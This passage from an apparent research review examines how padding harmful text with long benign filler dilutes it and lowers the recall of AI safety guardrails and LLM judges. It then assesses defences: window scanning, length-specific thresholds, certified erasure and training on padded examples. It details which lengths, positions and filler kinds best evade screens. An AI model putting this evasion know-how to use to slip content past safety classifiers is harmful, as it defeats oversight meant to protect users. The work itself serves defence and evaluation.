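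At 256 words, WildGuard has slightly higher recall than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. At 32,768 words, WildGuard catches two of 2,200 harmful texts, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still catches more than two-thirds. A conventional test on short text would resemble only the first column, so it would not reveal this difference.

Recall clearly declines overall as texts get longer, but Chen and colleagues are wrong to write that it decreases monotonically in every row. NemotronGuard V2's recall reaches its lowest point at about 4,096 words and then rises by eight points, and recall for both NemotronGuard V3 and LlamaGuard 4 rises slightly at the end. A buyer who tests one guardrail at one long length therefore can't assume that its recall is higher at every shorter length.

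Recall on benign texts, the share that a guardrail correctly passes, hardly changed on average. The paper's text gives the change as −1.30 points, but the figures in its table average +1.30. Individual configurations changed much more, in both directions. False alarms became rarer as texts got longer in 11 of the 15 configurations, and ShieldGemma ended up passing everything. False alarms increased most for WildGuard and NemotronGuard V3, reaching more than 40% for both.

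Those increases come largely from unreadable output. At 32,768 words, WildGuard failed to produce a readable verdict on 1,509 of 3,800 texts (39.7%), and Chen and colleagues scored every unreadable verdict as wrong, whether the text was harmful or benign. Only 689 benign texts were scored wrong, so at least 820 of the unreadable verdicts were on harmful texts and counted as misses. Those 820 make up 37% of the harmful texts. A provider that blocks any text without a readable verdict would have stopped them, along with hundreds of harmless documents. The test result therefore depends partly on how unreadable verdicts are handled, which is a decision separate from the model, and a tester should count them separately. The longest texts also exceeded WildGuard's limits, since it is built on a Mistral model with a window of about 32,000 tokens. But it had already lost most of its recall at 4,096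 words, well inside that window.

#### How much of the fall is dilution

Excluding the two loose configurations, average recall fell from 76.04% to 25.10% with filler, and from 85.41% to 67.50% with the harmful passage repeated instead. Recall therefore drops about 18 points even when the whole text is harmful, compared with 51 points when filler surrounds the passage. Dilution looks like a larger cause than length, although the extra copies may be hiding some of length's effect.

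A second analysis sorts the texts by the share taken up by the harmful passage. On the input side, recall was 73.7% when the passage made up at least half of the text and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. The low shares come mostly from the long texts, so this result is consistent with the dilution account but isn't independent evidence for it.

Other kinds of filler had a similar effect. When the team repeated the test on six guardrails, average recall fell by 41 points in real chatbot conversations, 35 in program code and 33 in Chinese Wikipedia. Recall was higher in code than in conversations at both 256 words (83.7% against 68.7%) and 32,768 words (49.0% against 27.3%). Each figure rests on only 50 harmful texts, but a gap this large is a reason to test with the kind of text a product handles. A coding assistant's screen and a companion chatbot's screen could have quite different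 miss rates even if they use the same model.

### Inputs, outputs and position

Recall fell somewhat more for outputs, from 83.5% for the highest harmful shares to 33.6% for the lowest, a loss of 50 points compared with 42 for inputs.

Position mattered more, and its effect differed between inputs and outputs. For inputs of up to 16,384 words, guardrails did best when the harmful passage was at the beginning or end. At 16,384 words, recall at those two positions averaged 31 points higher than at the three positions in between. At 32,768 words, recall at the end dropped from 55.49% to 31.27%, and the end no longer had an advantage. For outputs, only placement at the beginning made the passage easier to detect, and guardrails did about as badly at the end as in the middle. Pasting a harmful request below a long document is therefore one of the easier tests for a screen, at least until the document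 becomes very long.

When a guardrail reads both sides of an exchange, filler in the input can also change its verdict on the output. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents related to a question and adds them to what the model reads. They attached five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions. The verdict on the question changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and the verdict on the answer changed in 8.4%, even though the answer's wording stayed the same. They checked 150 of the changed answer verdicts by hand and found that the guardrail's original verdict had been correct in 64% of them.

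The five guardrails ranked differently for stability on inputs than on outputs. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable on inputs and the least stable on outputs. A good result on one is therefore weak evidence about the other, so the tester has to run both tests.

She and colleagues also tried benign questions that sound harmful. Most of the changed verdicts were corrections, because the Wikipedia text pushed the guardrail towards "safe" and so removed false alarms. They suggest that guardrails may have learned to associate encyclopedic text with safety, or may fall back on "safe" when the input gets complicated. If the first explanation is right, the filler itself counts as evidence of innocence, as the word "agenda" did for the spam filters. That explanation would also fit the 11 LongGuard configurations whose false alarms became rarer with length.

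### What happens inside the guardrail

A language model combines information from different parts of a text through attention. At each token, it computes weights that add up to one over the tokens so far, then takes a weighted average of what those tokens contribute. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. In a longer text, the same total weight is divided among more tokens, as with the softmax attention rule for probes.

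Chen and colleagues measured the weight that the last token processed before the label puts on the harmful passage in six of the guardrails, since the label depends on what reaches that token. As the text grew by a factor of 128, from 256 to 32,768 words, this weight fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. That is far less than the drop in the passage's share of the text, but some guardrails still missed the passage. When the text consisted of copies of the passage, the weight on harmful text rose with length.

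The second step concerns the model's raw scores for possible next words, called logits. The difference

margin = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe)

is positive when the guardrail is about to write "unsafe". With filler, the average margin on harmful texts shrank in all six guardrails, and in several much of the distribution moved below zero. With repeated passages there was no such shift.

Attention, margin and recall all fall together, but each might depend on length for a separate reason. To check, the researchers took 48 averages, one for each guardrail at each length, and computed correlations after removing the part that length explains. The remaining correlations were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. This suggests a link, but six guardrails measured at eight lengths don't make 48 independent observations, and the researchers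 describe the result as consistent with a causal link, but not proof of one.

They also measured margins only on harmful texts. If the margins on benign texts fell by the same amount, the guardrail can still tell the two apart, and a different threshold for long texts would recover much of the lost recall. If they didn't, the guardrail has lost the information it needs to separate them. Anyone repeating this analysis should plot the margins for both harmful and benign texts.

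#### What the interventions show

Two experiments changed something inside the guardrail. In the first, the researchers used texts of at least 8,192 words and hid everything except the harmful passage, which raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of filler visible instead of the passage, recall fell to 24.0%.

The first result confirms that the filler causes the misses, as the recall figures had already made fairly clear. It is weak evidence that the filler works through attention, because removing it would help whatever the mechanism. The second result is odd because the guardrails still called almost a quarter of the texts unsafe when the harmful passage was hidden. Perhaps the masking left traces of the passage, or perhaps it disturbs a guardrail's verdicts as Liu found it disturbs retrieval.

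The other experiment is better evidence of cause. The team picked the 5% of heads that most consistently favour the harmful passage and multiplied their attention to it, without altering the text. Multiplying by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing, so attention in these particular heads affects the verdict. But the largest gain is less than a third of the 22 points that came from hiding the filler, so most of the damage from dilution comes either from other heads or from something other than the final token's attention. The researchers built one repair on this finding, with mixed but generally positive results, and another that splits the text into windows.

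### Six judges that padding hardly affected

Two months after LongGuard, Li and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict it. They padded 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, with 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 tokens of benign text split around each request. In two other variants, they put 4,000 tokens all before or all after the request. For each of the six judges in the table above, at most 5% of the requests it had originally flagged got through. A second set of requests gave the same result.

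The harmful share was about as low as in any other study. JailbreakBench requests average about 13 words, and 16,000 tokens are roughly 12,000 words, so harmful text made up about 0.1% of the input. In LongGuard, average recall had already fallen to about 45% at 4,096 words.

The researchers call their result inconclusive. They meant to compare requests that a judge only just blocks with requests that it blocks by a wide margin, because filler should matter most near the threshold. But only five of the 79 JailbreakBench requests that Jev blocked scored within 0.2 of the threshold, too few for a borderline group. The researchers instead used short, blunt questions from another test set, XSTest, and found afterwards that Jev scored those even further from the threshold. The experiment therefore doesn't show how filler affects borderline requests.

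The scoring makes this worse because an attack counts as successful only if the request passes. The policy blocks a request when its probability of harm is 0.70 or more, sends it to review from 0.35 to 0.70, and lets it pass below 0.35. A request that starts at 0.95 therefore has to drop by more than 0.60 to count as a success, so padding could weaken the judges' confidence considerably and the results would still show no effect.

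Borderline items are the ones whose verdicts change. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that across five identical runs of Jev on a grading task, verdicts changed only on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. A tester who owns the screen can find such items by scoring a large pool of passages in advance and keeping those near the threshold. It is wise to score them twice, because some will have landed there by chance.

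There is also no matching figure for padded benign requests. A judge that flags longer messages more often would do well in this test, and Jev already flags 27% of difficult benign requests without padding. Even so, the fact that GPT-6 Astra and four others kept flagging requests that made up a thousandth of the text needs an explanation, and the result is probably correct for clearly harmful requests.

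### Holding the number of harmful sentences fixed

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed single sentences labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic with harmless ones and numbered the list. They asked three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to return the numbers of the harmful sentences. In the dilution experiment, they fixed the number of harmful sentences at a value between 10 and 100 and added harmless ones to make lists of up to 200 sentences. They repeated every setting 128 times with different sentences.

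Recall and precision (the share of flagged sentences that are harmful) both fell as harmless sentences were added. Only the fall in recall is evidence of dilution. Precision would drop even if the model judged each sentence as before, because more harmless sentences produce more false alarms. The same happens in ordinary traffic when attacks are rare.

A fall in recall in this study is also less serious than the same fall in a screen's recall would be, because these models had to find every harmful sentence and a screen needs to detect only one. If a model has an independent one-half chance of finding each of ten harmful sentences, it misses all ten in about one list in a thousand. The study therefore doesn't show that a yes-or-no verdict on the same list would have failed.

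The number of sentences the models flagged stayed close to the number that were harmful, even in long lists where they picked many of the wrong ones. They seem to have estimated the amount of harm fairly well without locating it exactly. When given one sentence at a time, the same models flagged far too many. Llama 3 caught 98% of toxic sentences this way, but fewer than a third of its flags were correct.

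The researchers also found that harmful sentences were generally easiest to detect near the start of a list and hardest near the end, whereas LongGuard's guardrails usually did well at the end of an input. The two results may not conflict, since the researchers' lists were only about 1,500 tokens long and a quarter of each was harmful. But the difference is a reason not to copy another study's choice of where to put the harmful text.

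### Why the results disagree

Model capability is the most obvious difference. LongGuard's guardrails have between 4 and 20 billion parameters, while most of the judges that withstood padding are among the strongest models available. LongGuard's results provide some support for this explanation. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the largest model in it, lost only five points of recall up to 16,384 words. That is about 6% of what it originally caught, close to the upper end of what Li and colleagues found. The difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash Lite also supports it. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) provides similar evidence. Removing irrelevant text raised the score of Haiku, a small Claude model, from 0.196 to 0.279 on a long-document test, while larger models were already near the maximum.

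Size alone can't explain the difference, since PolyGuard, with 7 billion parameters, held up far better than LlamaGuard 4, with 12 billion. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) found that even frontier models used as classifiers miss more after very long stretches of benign text. Their longest texts were about fifty times as long as the padding in the judge comparison, so capability may mainly determine how much padding a screen can tolerate.

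The length of the training texts probably matters as well. Fine-tuning a guardrail on short messages doesn't train it to find a small harmful part in a long harmless text. General-purpose models are trained to find things in long documents, even if none of that training concerns safety. This would explain why guardrails built on capable long-context models can still fail, as LlamaGuard 3 does. It is built on Llama 3.1 but loses most of its recall within 4,096 words. The clearest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's attention probe, where adding long texts to the training data removed nearly all of the misses on long attacks. Among the judges and guardrails compared here, the more capable models were also trained on longer texts, so neither study can separate the two effects.

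Filler is a third candidate. Li and colleagues repeated one benign paragraph until they reached the required length, and a harmful request may stand out against that repetition. LongGuard used Wikipedia chunks, so the subject kept changing. When the chunks were on the same topic as the harmful passage, recall was two to four points higher than with random chunks, perhaps because related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to harm. A study by She and colleagues found nearly the reverse: for most of the output guardrails tested, relevant documents caused slightly more changes than random ones. These effects are small and inconsistent, and every natural filler in LongGuard lowered recall substantially. A repeated paragraph might not, but nobody has tested one on the guardrails that failed.

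The judges also had a different task from a guardrail, which assigns one label to the whole message. They answered specific questions, such as whether the message asks for help in causing physical harm or breaking the law, and rated how serious the result would be. A specific question encourages a model to search the message for a matching request, whereas it can decide whether a message is safe from an overall impression. Liu's retrieval results are consistent with this explanation. Models were asked for an exact fact, and even those with half a billion parameters found it in 4,000 tokens of neutral text almost every time. Their accuracy collapsed only when the filler contained rival answers to the same question.

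Rewording the question has helped little so far, though. She and colleagues told their guardrails to ignore any retrieved documents and judge only the query or the answer. Fewer verdicts changed in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails, a larger fraction of the remaining changes on inputs were for the worse. Asking GPT-oss-120B to reason at length lowered its rate of changed verdicts on inputs by only about half a point. The models that were explicitly told to find harmful sentences and list them by number still lost recall.

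The most likely explanation seems to be capability combined with experience of long text, with smaller contributions from the question and the filler. One experiment could settle most of this by giving GPT-6 Astra and LlamaGuard 3 the same padded requests, in both repeated and varied filler, and asking each model both kinds of question. It would need a few thousand calls, fewer than a tenth of the 64,478 that Li and colleagues made.

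## Scanning in windows and its cost in false alarms

Screens that miss a harmful passage in a long document usually flag it in a short one. The simplest repair is therefore to cut the text into short windows, run the screen on each, and flag the whole text if the screen flags any window. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word window, however long the document is. This method doesn't require changing the screen, so it also works with a closed commercial product.

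Scanning in windows applies the same multiple-instance learning rule as the spam filters, but to parts of fixed length, so extra filler can't crowd out the harmful passage.

### Choosing the windows

A window should be long enough to hold a typical harmful passage but short enough that the passage fills much of it. Chen and colleagues tried consecutive, non-overlapping windows of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words.

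With end-to-end windows, a boundary can cut the passage in two. For a 100-word passage and 256-word windows, this happens about 39% of the time, and in the worst case each window gets 50 words of it. If the windows overlap instead, with a new *W*-word window starting every *s* words, any passage of up to *W* − *s* + 1 words lies entirely inside at least one window. Starting a 256-word window every 128 words therefore covers every passage of up to 129 words, but it doubles the number of windows.

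The operator also has to choose how to combine the verdicts from each window. Requiring two flagged windows would remove most isolated errors, but a harmful passage that fits inside one window would then get through. A majority vote would miss a single harmful window among 128, since the other 127 would outvote it.

### What a window leaves out

Scanning in windows removes context along with filler. Suppose a novelist asks a model to edit a chapter in which one character threatens another. The window containing the threat may have no sign that the text is fiction, so the screen raises a false alarm. Missing context can also cause the screen to overlook harmful content. A window from the middle of an answer might contain "repeat the previous step at a higher temperature" without the step itself. If an author spreads the harm over several windows, it may not be visible in any of them.

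*FreoStream* describes how screens that judge unfinished answers refuse too much sensitive but benign content and catch fewer jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training). Those screens lack only the text still to come, while a window in the middle of a document also lacks the text before it. An operator can restore some context by putting the user's request at the top of every window, but the screen then has to reread the request each time.

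The LongGuard results suggest that short windows are individually less reliable. Six guardrails scanned each benign text in 64 windows, so the number of chances for a false alarm stayed the same. They flagged 34.93% of the texts with 512-word windows, 39.08% with 256-word windows and 44.27% with 64-word windows. One possible explanation is that short windows lose context. Another is that many of the benign passages in this test resemble harmful ones, and longer windows dilute these passages as well as harmful ones.

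### How false alarms add up

Let *p* be the probability that the screen flags one benign window. If the windows are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so it flags the text with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of *p* = 0.1% per window and 64 independent windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 6.2%. Few providers could accept that rate, although 0.1% looked good for short messages.

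To hold the rate for the whole text to some target *P*, the operator needs a per-window rate of

*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

which is very close to *P*/*n* when *P* is small. For a target of 0.1% and 64 windows, the per-window rate has to be about 0.0016%, or one benign window in 64,000.

Getting there means raising the threshold, which increases the miss rate by an amount that depends on how the scores are distributed. As an illustration, suppose that the scores of benign and harmful windows both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the screen misses 10% of harmful windows when it flags 0.1% of benign ones:

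| Length of text, in words | Windows of 256 words | Benign texts flagged at *p* = 0.1% | *p* needed to flag 0.1% of benign texts | Miss rate at that *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.8% | 0.0125% | 24% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 6.2% | 0.0016% | 42% |
| 131,072 | 512 | 40% | 0.0002% | 60% |
| 750,000 | about 2,930 | 95% | 0.00003% | 72% |

The last row corresponds to roughly a million tokens. Real scores won't be exactly normal, and they probably deviate most in the extreme tail, where these thresholds lie, but the general pattern is plausible. Padding still helps the attacker, because the operator has to use a higher threshold for longer texts. However, the benefit grows much more slowly than it does against an averaged score, since the filler has to grow about eightfold for each step down the table.

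### Why real windows behave differently

Scores for windows from the same document aren't independent. A toxicology textbook may have hundreds of windows that come close to the threshold, while a long spreadsheet has none. In the extreme case, every window of a text gets the same result, and scanning 64 windows flags no more benign texts than scanning one.

The false-alarm rate for a whole text can't exceed *n* × *p*, where *n* is the number of windows and *p* is the average false-alarm rate for windows from texts of that kind. This is true regardless of how the windows depend on each other. Dividing the target rate for the whole text by *n* therefore gives a safe limit for each window, but that limit may be needlessly strict and reduce recall a lot. This guarantee holds only if *p* is measured on windows from long documents, because a paragraph from the middle of a report doesn't look like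 a complete short message.

In Chen and colleagues' figures, false alarms grow more slowly with the number of windows than independence predicts. With 64-word windows, the six guardrails flagged 21.78% of benign texts with four windows and 44.27% of those with 64. If every extra window added the same independent risk, they would have flagged about 96% of texts with 512 windows, but they flagged 75.45%. Correlation between windows would produce this pattern, but so would averaging over six guardrails with very different false-alarm rates. A 75% false-alarm rate is still terrible, and ordinary documents might well be flagged even more often than this pre-screened filler.

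### Setting thresholds by length

The operator can avoid the formula altogether by measuring benign traffic:

1. Collect benign texts from the product itself and group them by length.
2. Scan each text with the windows and overlap that the deployed screen will use, and record its highest window score.
3. In each group, set the threshold so that the highest score exceeds it in 0.1% of texts, or whatever the target is.

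These highest scores come from whole documents, so they already reflect any correlation between windows. Google DeepMind's probe that flagged 44% of long benign inputs used a threshold chosen on short texts, a mistake this procedure avoids. If a guardrail outputs only a label, the difference between its logits for "unsafe" and "safe" can serve as the score.

Enough long texts are hard to get. In a group of 10,000, a false-alarm target of 0.1% leaves only ten above the threshold, and chance could easily make that seven or thirteen. The groups of the longest texts may contain only a few hundred each, so the operator will probably have to fit a smooth curve through the better-measured lengths. Unnoticed attacks in the traffic matter less, because if one text in 100,000 is harmful, a group of 10,000 will usually contain none.

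The false-alarm rate also doesn't have to be the same for every length. Suppose 99% of texts are short and the screen flags 0.1% of them. If the operator allows 1% on the remaining long texts, the overall rate rises only to about 0.11%, and the screen keeps far more of its recall where dilution is possible. But the long texts tend to come from the same people, so a programmer who pastes in a codebase all day would see ten times as many false alarms per request as everyone else.

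### LongGuard's two repairs

Chen and colleagues compared window scanning, which they call chunked detection, with attention sharpening, a repair that leaves the text whole. Sharpening uses their finding that a few attention heads give more weight to the harmful passage. It divides the scores in those heads by a temperature *τ* below 1 before the softmax turns them into weights. At *τ* = 0.5, this squares the ratio between any two weights.

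If a passage of 100 harmful tokens sits among 10,000 filler tokens, and an attention head gives each harmful token ten times the weight of a filler token, the passage gets about 9% of the head's attention. Squaring the weights makes each harmful token count a hundred times as much as a filler token, which raises the passage's share to half. The method doesn't require knowing where the harmful text is, but it does require access to the model's internals, so it is only possible with open guardrails.

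The repair settings come from a routing table. For each guardrail, the researchers grouped inputs and outputs separately into eight length ranges, then picked the setting with the highest F1 in each of the 16 groups, with "no change" as one option. At run time, the guardrail first classifies the text normally. If the result is "unsafe", it is final. Otherwise, the system looks up the repair setting in the table and applies it.

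The averages for six guardrails on texts kept out of the fitting were:

| | F1 | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.86 | 82.39% | 16.92% |
| Windows with routing | 82.03 | 80.31% | 29.40% |
| Attention sharpening with routing | 76.41 | 82.65% | 21.94% |

Sharpening helps less on the longest texts. At 32,768 words, its best fixed setting reached an average F1 of 56.22, compared with 78.10 for scanning in windows and 40.21 with no repair.

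Almost all the gains from window scanning went to guardrails that had been performing badly. Across five test collections, it raised the average score of both NemotronGuards by 40 points and that of LlamaGuard 3 by 26. Qwen3Guard gained 1.75 points and PolyGuard lost 0.08. On two collections of long outputs, Qwen3Guard scored the same with and without window scanning, presumably because the routing table had selected "no change". Operators should therefore measure how well a guardrail performs before adding window scanning.

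Some of the average gain has little to do with finding diluted text. YuFeng-XGuard's recall on one collection of long attacks rose from 10.62% to 100%, but 88.1% of its original answers there had been unreadable. Sharpening also lowered the average false-alarm rate on both collections of long outputs, in one case from 24.85% to 15.79%, even though the routing can't withdraw an "unsafe" verdict. Unreadable answers probably explain this too. They counted as errors, so running the guardrail again could remove some false alarms.

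Window scanning processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single reading for 256-word texts and 2.94 times as many for 32,768-word texts. Over the same range, the ratio for sharpening rose from 1.48 to 1.76. For the longer texts, the windows used more tokens than a second reading would, probably because each window includes its own copy of the guardrail's instructions. Token counts may exaggerate the difference in time, because the operator can run the windows in parallel and attention over many short windows takes less arithmetic than over one long text.

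Routing added little beyond what a single window setting achieved. The average score over the five collections was 61.77 without any repair, 82.16 with a single window setting for everything, and 83.56 with the full routing table. Most operators could skip the table and work on thresholds instead.

### What the F1 scores hide

One can write F1 as

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of harmful texts caught, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses. One false alarm costs as much as one miss. That might be reasonable on the LongGuard benchmark, where harmful texts outnumber benign ones, but not in real traffic, where they are very rare.

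The F1 and precision figures imply that window scanning raised average recall from about 55% to about 85%. At those rates, if 100 of ten million requests were harmful, the screen would catch about 30 more of them, but false alarms would rise from 1.7 million to 2.9 million, or about 40,000 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Ordinary requests are mostly short and would set off far fewer alarms than these test passages. But false alarms would have to be thousands of times rarer for the extra catches to look worthwhile.

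F1 also leads to the wrong choice of window. These are the averages for the six guardrails at 16,384 words, without routing:

| Window | Windows per text | F1 | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 words | 256 | 77.28 | 64.20% |
| 128 words | 128 | 78.38 | 48.88% |
| 256 words | 64 | 78.27 | 39.08% |
| 512 words | 32 | 77.71 | 29.72% |

Windows of 128 words had the highest F1, 0.67 points above 512-word windows, but they flagged 19 percentage points more of the benign texts. The F1 gain may be noise, because F1 on 256-word texts was a point lower with a 256-word window than with no windows, even though that window covers the whole text. An operator would do better to fix the false-alarm rate first, then compare the recall of different window lengths at that rate. The best length could be more than 512 words, which the study didn't try.

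### Guarantees from erasing text

Good test results can't rule out filler that nobody has tried. Certified methods can, within a stated limit.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a procedure designed to stop attackers from disguising a harmful request by adding tokens to it. In the simplest case, the attacker can add tokens only at the end. The procedure checks the whole prompt, then erases up to *d* tokens from the end, one at a time, and checks what remains after each erasure. It flags the prompt if the underlying screen flags the whole prompt or any of the shortened ones.

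If the attacker has added no more than *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so erase-and-check must flag the padded prompt whenever the screen flags the original, whatever the added tokens are. This guarantees that its recall under such attacks is at least the screen's recall on unaltered requests. Kumar and colleagues measured that recall as 92% for a prompted Llama 2 and 100% for a small trained classifier, though they tested the classifier on only 120 prompts.

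Cost depends on where the attacker can put the tokens. For a 30-token prompt:

- **At the end:** covering up to 20 added tokens takes 20 extra checks.
- **In one block anywhere:** covering up to 20 takes about 400.
- **Scattered anywhere:** covering just six takes about 770,000. In the team's tests on short prompts, this took 28 seconds per prompt.

As with windows, every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. When the block could be anywhere, Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell so much that the team stopped at 12 tokens. The small classifier still passed 118 of 120 safe prompts (98.3%) at 30 tokens, probably because its training data included safe prompts with parts erased. But a false-alarm rate of 1.7% would be far too high for ordinary traffic.

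The team also tried shortcuts that give up the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of prompts with a 20-token attack at the end.

Erase-and-check was designed to counter short strings of near-gibberish, but dilution adds thousands of tokens. Covering 30,000 tokens at the end of a request would take 30,000 checks, many of them on very long texts.

#### Deleting at random

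Related methods delete tokens at random, classify the rest, repeat this many times and take the most common verdict. *RS-Del* (2023) applies this to malware and can guarantee that a verdict will stay the same if up to 128 bytes are changed, without much loss of accuracy. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the method to text. Unlike erase-and-check, these methods provide guarantees that also cover deleted and substituted tokens.

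Added tokens alone are enough to show why the method can't stop dilution. Suppose each token disappears with probability *ψ*, and the classifier flags a fraction *μ* of the randomly shortened copies of a harmful request. After the attacker adds *r* tokens, all of them disappear with probability *ψ*ʳ, and what remains is then a shortened copy of the original. The classifier therefore flags at least *μψ*ʳ of the new copies, and the verdict is safe from change as long as

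*μψ*ʳ > ½

With *μ* = 0.99 and *ψ* = 0.9, the method covers six added tokens. Raising *ψ* to 0.99 covers 67, but the method then keeps an average of only one token from a 100-token request, and the classifier would still have to recognise the harm 99% of the time. To cover 30,000 tokens of filler, the method could keep only about one token in 44,000.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the deletion rate rise with the length of the text, so that roughly the same number of tokens remains from any long text. On reviews, spam and unreliable news, the average number of edits covered rose by more than half. Each verdict took 1,000 runs of the classifier, and each certificate another 4,000.

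This refinement makes a misuse screen more vulnerable to dilution. If the method keeps 50 tokens of a 30,000-token text that contains 100 harmful ones, about 85% of the copies contain no harmful tokens, so the method returns a benign verdict. The method suits tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable, where the evidence runs through the whole text and a few added words should not change the verdict. A misuse screen, however, should change its verdict on a long benign document when someone inserts one harmful sentence.

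#### Voting and its opposite

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) certify malware detectors by cutting a program into chunks, classifying each and taking a majority vote. If the detector considers *a* chunks malicious and *b* benign, the verdict can stay "malicious" after an attacker inserts up to *a* − *b* chunks. A program with eight malicious chunks and two benign ones is still classified as malicious after six more are inserted. They also pad each section of the program to a whole number of chunks, so that inserted material can't shift the chunk boundaries in the rest of the program.

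Voting works for a malware detector trained to recognise malware from any chunk of a file, but most windows of a diluted text contain nothing harmful and could outvote the harmful ones. If one flagged window is enough to flag the whole text, adding more windows cannot cancel the flag as long as the flagged window stays intact, but a single error is also enough to flag a benign text.

Filler can disturb a window by shifting its boundaries or sharing its space. Combining the two ideas, by checking every unbroken stretch of up to *K* tokens, would remove that weakness. One of those stretches would be exactly the harmful passage, so the screen would flag any passage of up to *K* tokens that it flags on its own, no matter how much filler surrounded it. The number of checks is about *K* times the length of the text, or six million for a 40,000-token text and passages of up to 150 tokens. Moving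 the start and end of each stretch ten tokens at a time would cut this to about 60,000. But the closest stretch would then include a few stray tokens or miss a few of the passage's own, so the screen would be certain to flag the passage only if it could tolerate such small differences.

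## Hardening by training on diluted examples

A developer who can retrain the screen can also add padded texts to the training data so that the classifier learns to ignore the filler. The screen can then process the whole text at once, which keeps the context that splitting it into windows would lose, and each verdict takes no more compute than before. But it is easy to build the training data badly, and a careless test will make failed training look successful.

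### Building the training set

The developer needs harmful passages, ordinary benign passages and hard negatives, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the passages into training and test sets before padding anything. Otherwise the same request will appear in both, in different filler. When Kramár and colleagues checked their 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 contained requests that were also in the short training data, which left only 436.
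2. Collect filler from several domains that the product handles, such as code, chat and business reports, and remove anything harmful.
3. For each padded example, pick a domain, a length and a position at random. Build the filler once and use it twice, around a harmful passage and around a benign passage of similar length.
4. Use hard negatives for a good share of the benign passages.
5. Keep the unpadded examples, so that the screen doesn't get worse on short text.
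6. Leave some filler domains out of training altogether, and test on those.

Step 3 matters most. If the two texts in a pair have identical filler, the classifier can only tell them apart by the passage.

The lengths should match real traffic, which may be longer than the developer expects. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic found that the average input was about 19,300 tokens. But long examples take more compute to train on. If a training set has 10,000 texts averaging 300 words, padding 1,000 of them to 32,768 words makes the set about twelve times as large. Spreading the same 1,000 evenly over the eight lengths in LongGuard's test, from 256 to 32,768 words, makes it less than four times as large.

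Step 6 tests whether the classifier has learned to ignore filler in general or only the filler it has seen. A random split of the finished texts can't show this, because the test filler would resemble the training filler. Anthropic had a related problem when it trained language models themselves to resist known attacks. The resistance they learned did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

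### What goes wrong if only the harmful examples have filler

Suppose a developer hears that a screen misses padded attacks and adds padded attacks to the training data, but no padded benign texts. In this invented dataset of 400 texts, the classifier can find a harmful passage in 95% of short texts but only 60% of padded ones, and it wrongly flags 1% of benign texts. It could look for harm everywhere, or it could flag every long text and look for harm only in the short ones:

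| Training examples | Correct if it looks for harm | Correct if it flags every long text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful, short | 95 | 95 |
| 100 harmful, padded | 60 | 100 |
| 200 benign, short | 198 | 198 |
| Total out of 400 | 353 | 393 |

Training favours the second rule because length is easy to detect and the rule makes fewer errors. Once the classifier has learned it, it makes no errors on long training texts, so further training doesn't improve its ability to find harmful passages in them. The classifier would have perfect recall on a test set of padded attacks, but it would flag every long document in use.

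If we replace 100 of the short benign texts with padded ones, looking for harm still gets 353 texts right, but flagging every long text gets only 294 right. The shortcut no longer scores higher than looking for harm, so training can improve the classifier by teaching it to catch the 40 padded attacks it still misses.

Matching the lengths of the harmful and benign examples isn't enough. If the harmful passages sit in encyclopedia articles and the benign ones in code, the classifier can learn that encyclopedia articles are harmful. If the long benign texts are natural documents, only the padded attacks have an abrupt change of subject where the passage begins and ends. The classifier may learn to detect those changes, so the benign texts also need an inserted passage.

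A classifier can also learn the opposite shortcut, that long text is safe. This can happen if a provider tries to reduce false alarms on long documents by adding thousands of them from real traffic to the training data, all labeled "benign", while the harmful examples are still short. Padding will then work better than before.

Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of this failure in a guardrail model, but older classifiers have failed in similar ways. Fleshman and colleagues' malware network treated short files as slightly suspicious because the malware in its training data was shorter, and retrained spam filters began to count innocent words as signs of spam. A developer can check for this by scoring filler on its own and by scoring benign passages with and without filler. If the filler alone moves the score much in either direction, the classifier has learned to treat filler as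 a sign of harmful or benign content.

### Training a probe on long texts

The most direct evidence that long training texts help comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár and colleagues took the attention probe design that had missed 87.88% of long attacks and trained it on long texts as well as short ones. Its miss rate fell to 1.34%. The earlier failure evidently came from the training data, since the same design could handle a million tokens. By the earlier arithmetic, long examples require a larger gap in attention weights than short ones do, so training on them pushes the probe to learn that larger gap.

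The team got nearly the same result by changing the pooling rule and training only on short texts:

| Probe | Training texts | Long attacks missed | Long benign inputs flagged | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Short hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | short | 87.88% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 10.07% |
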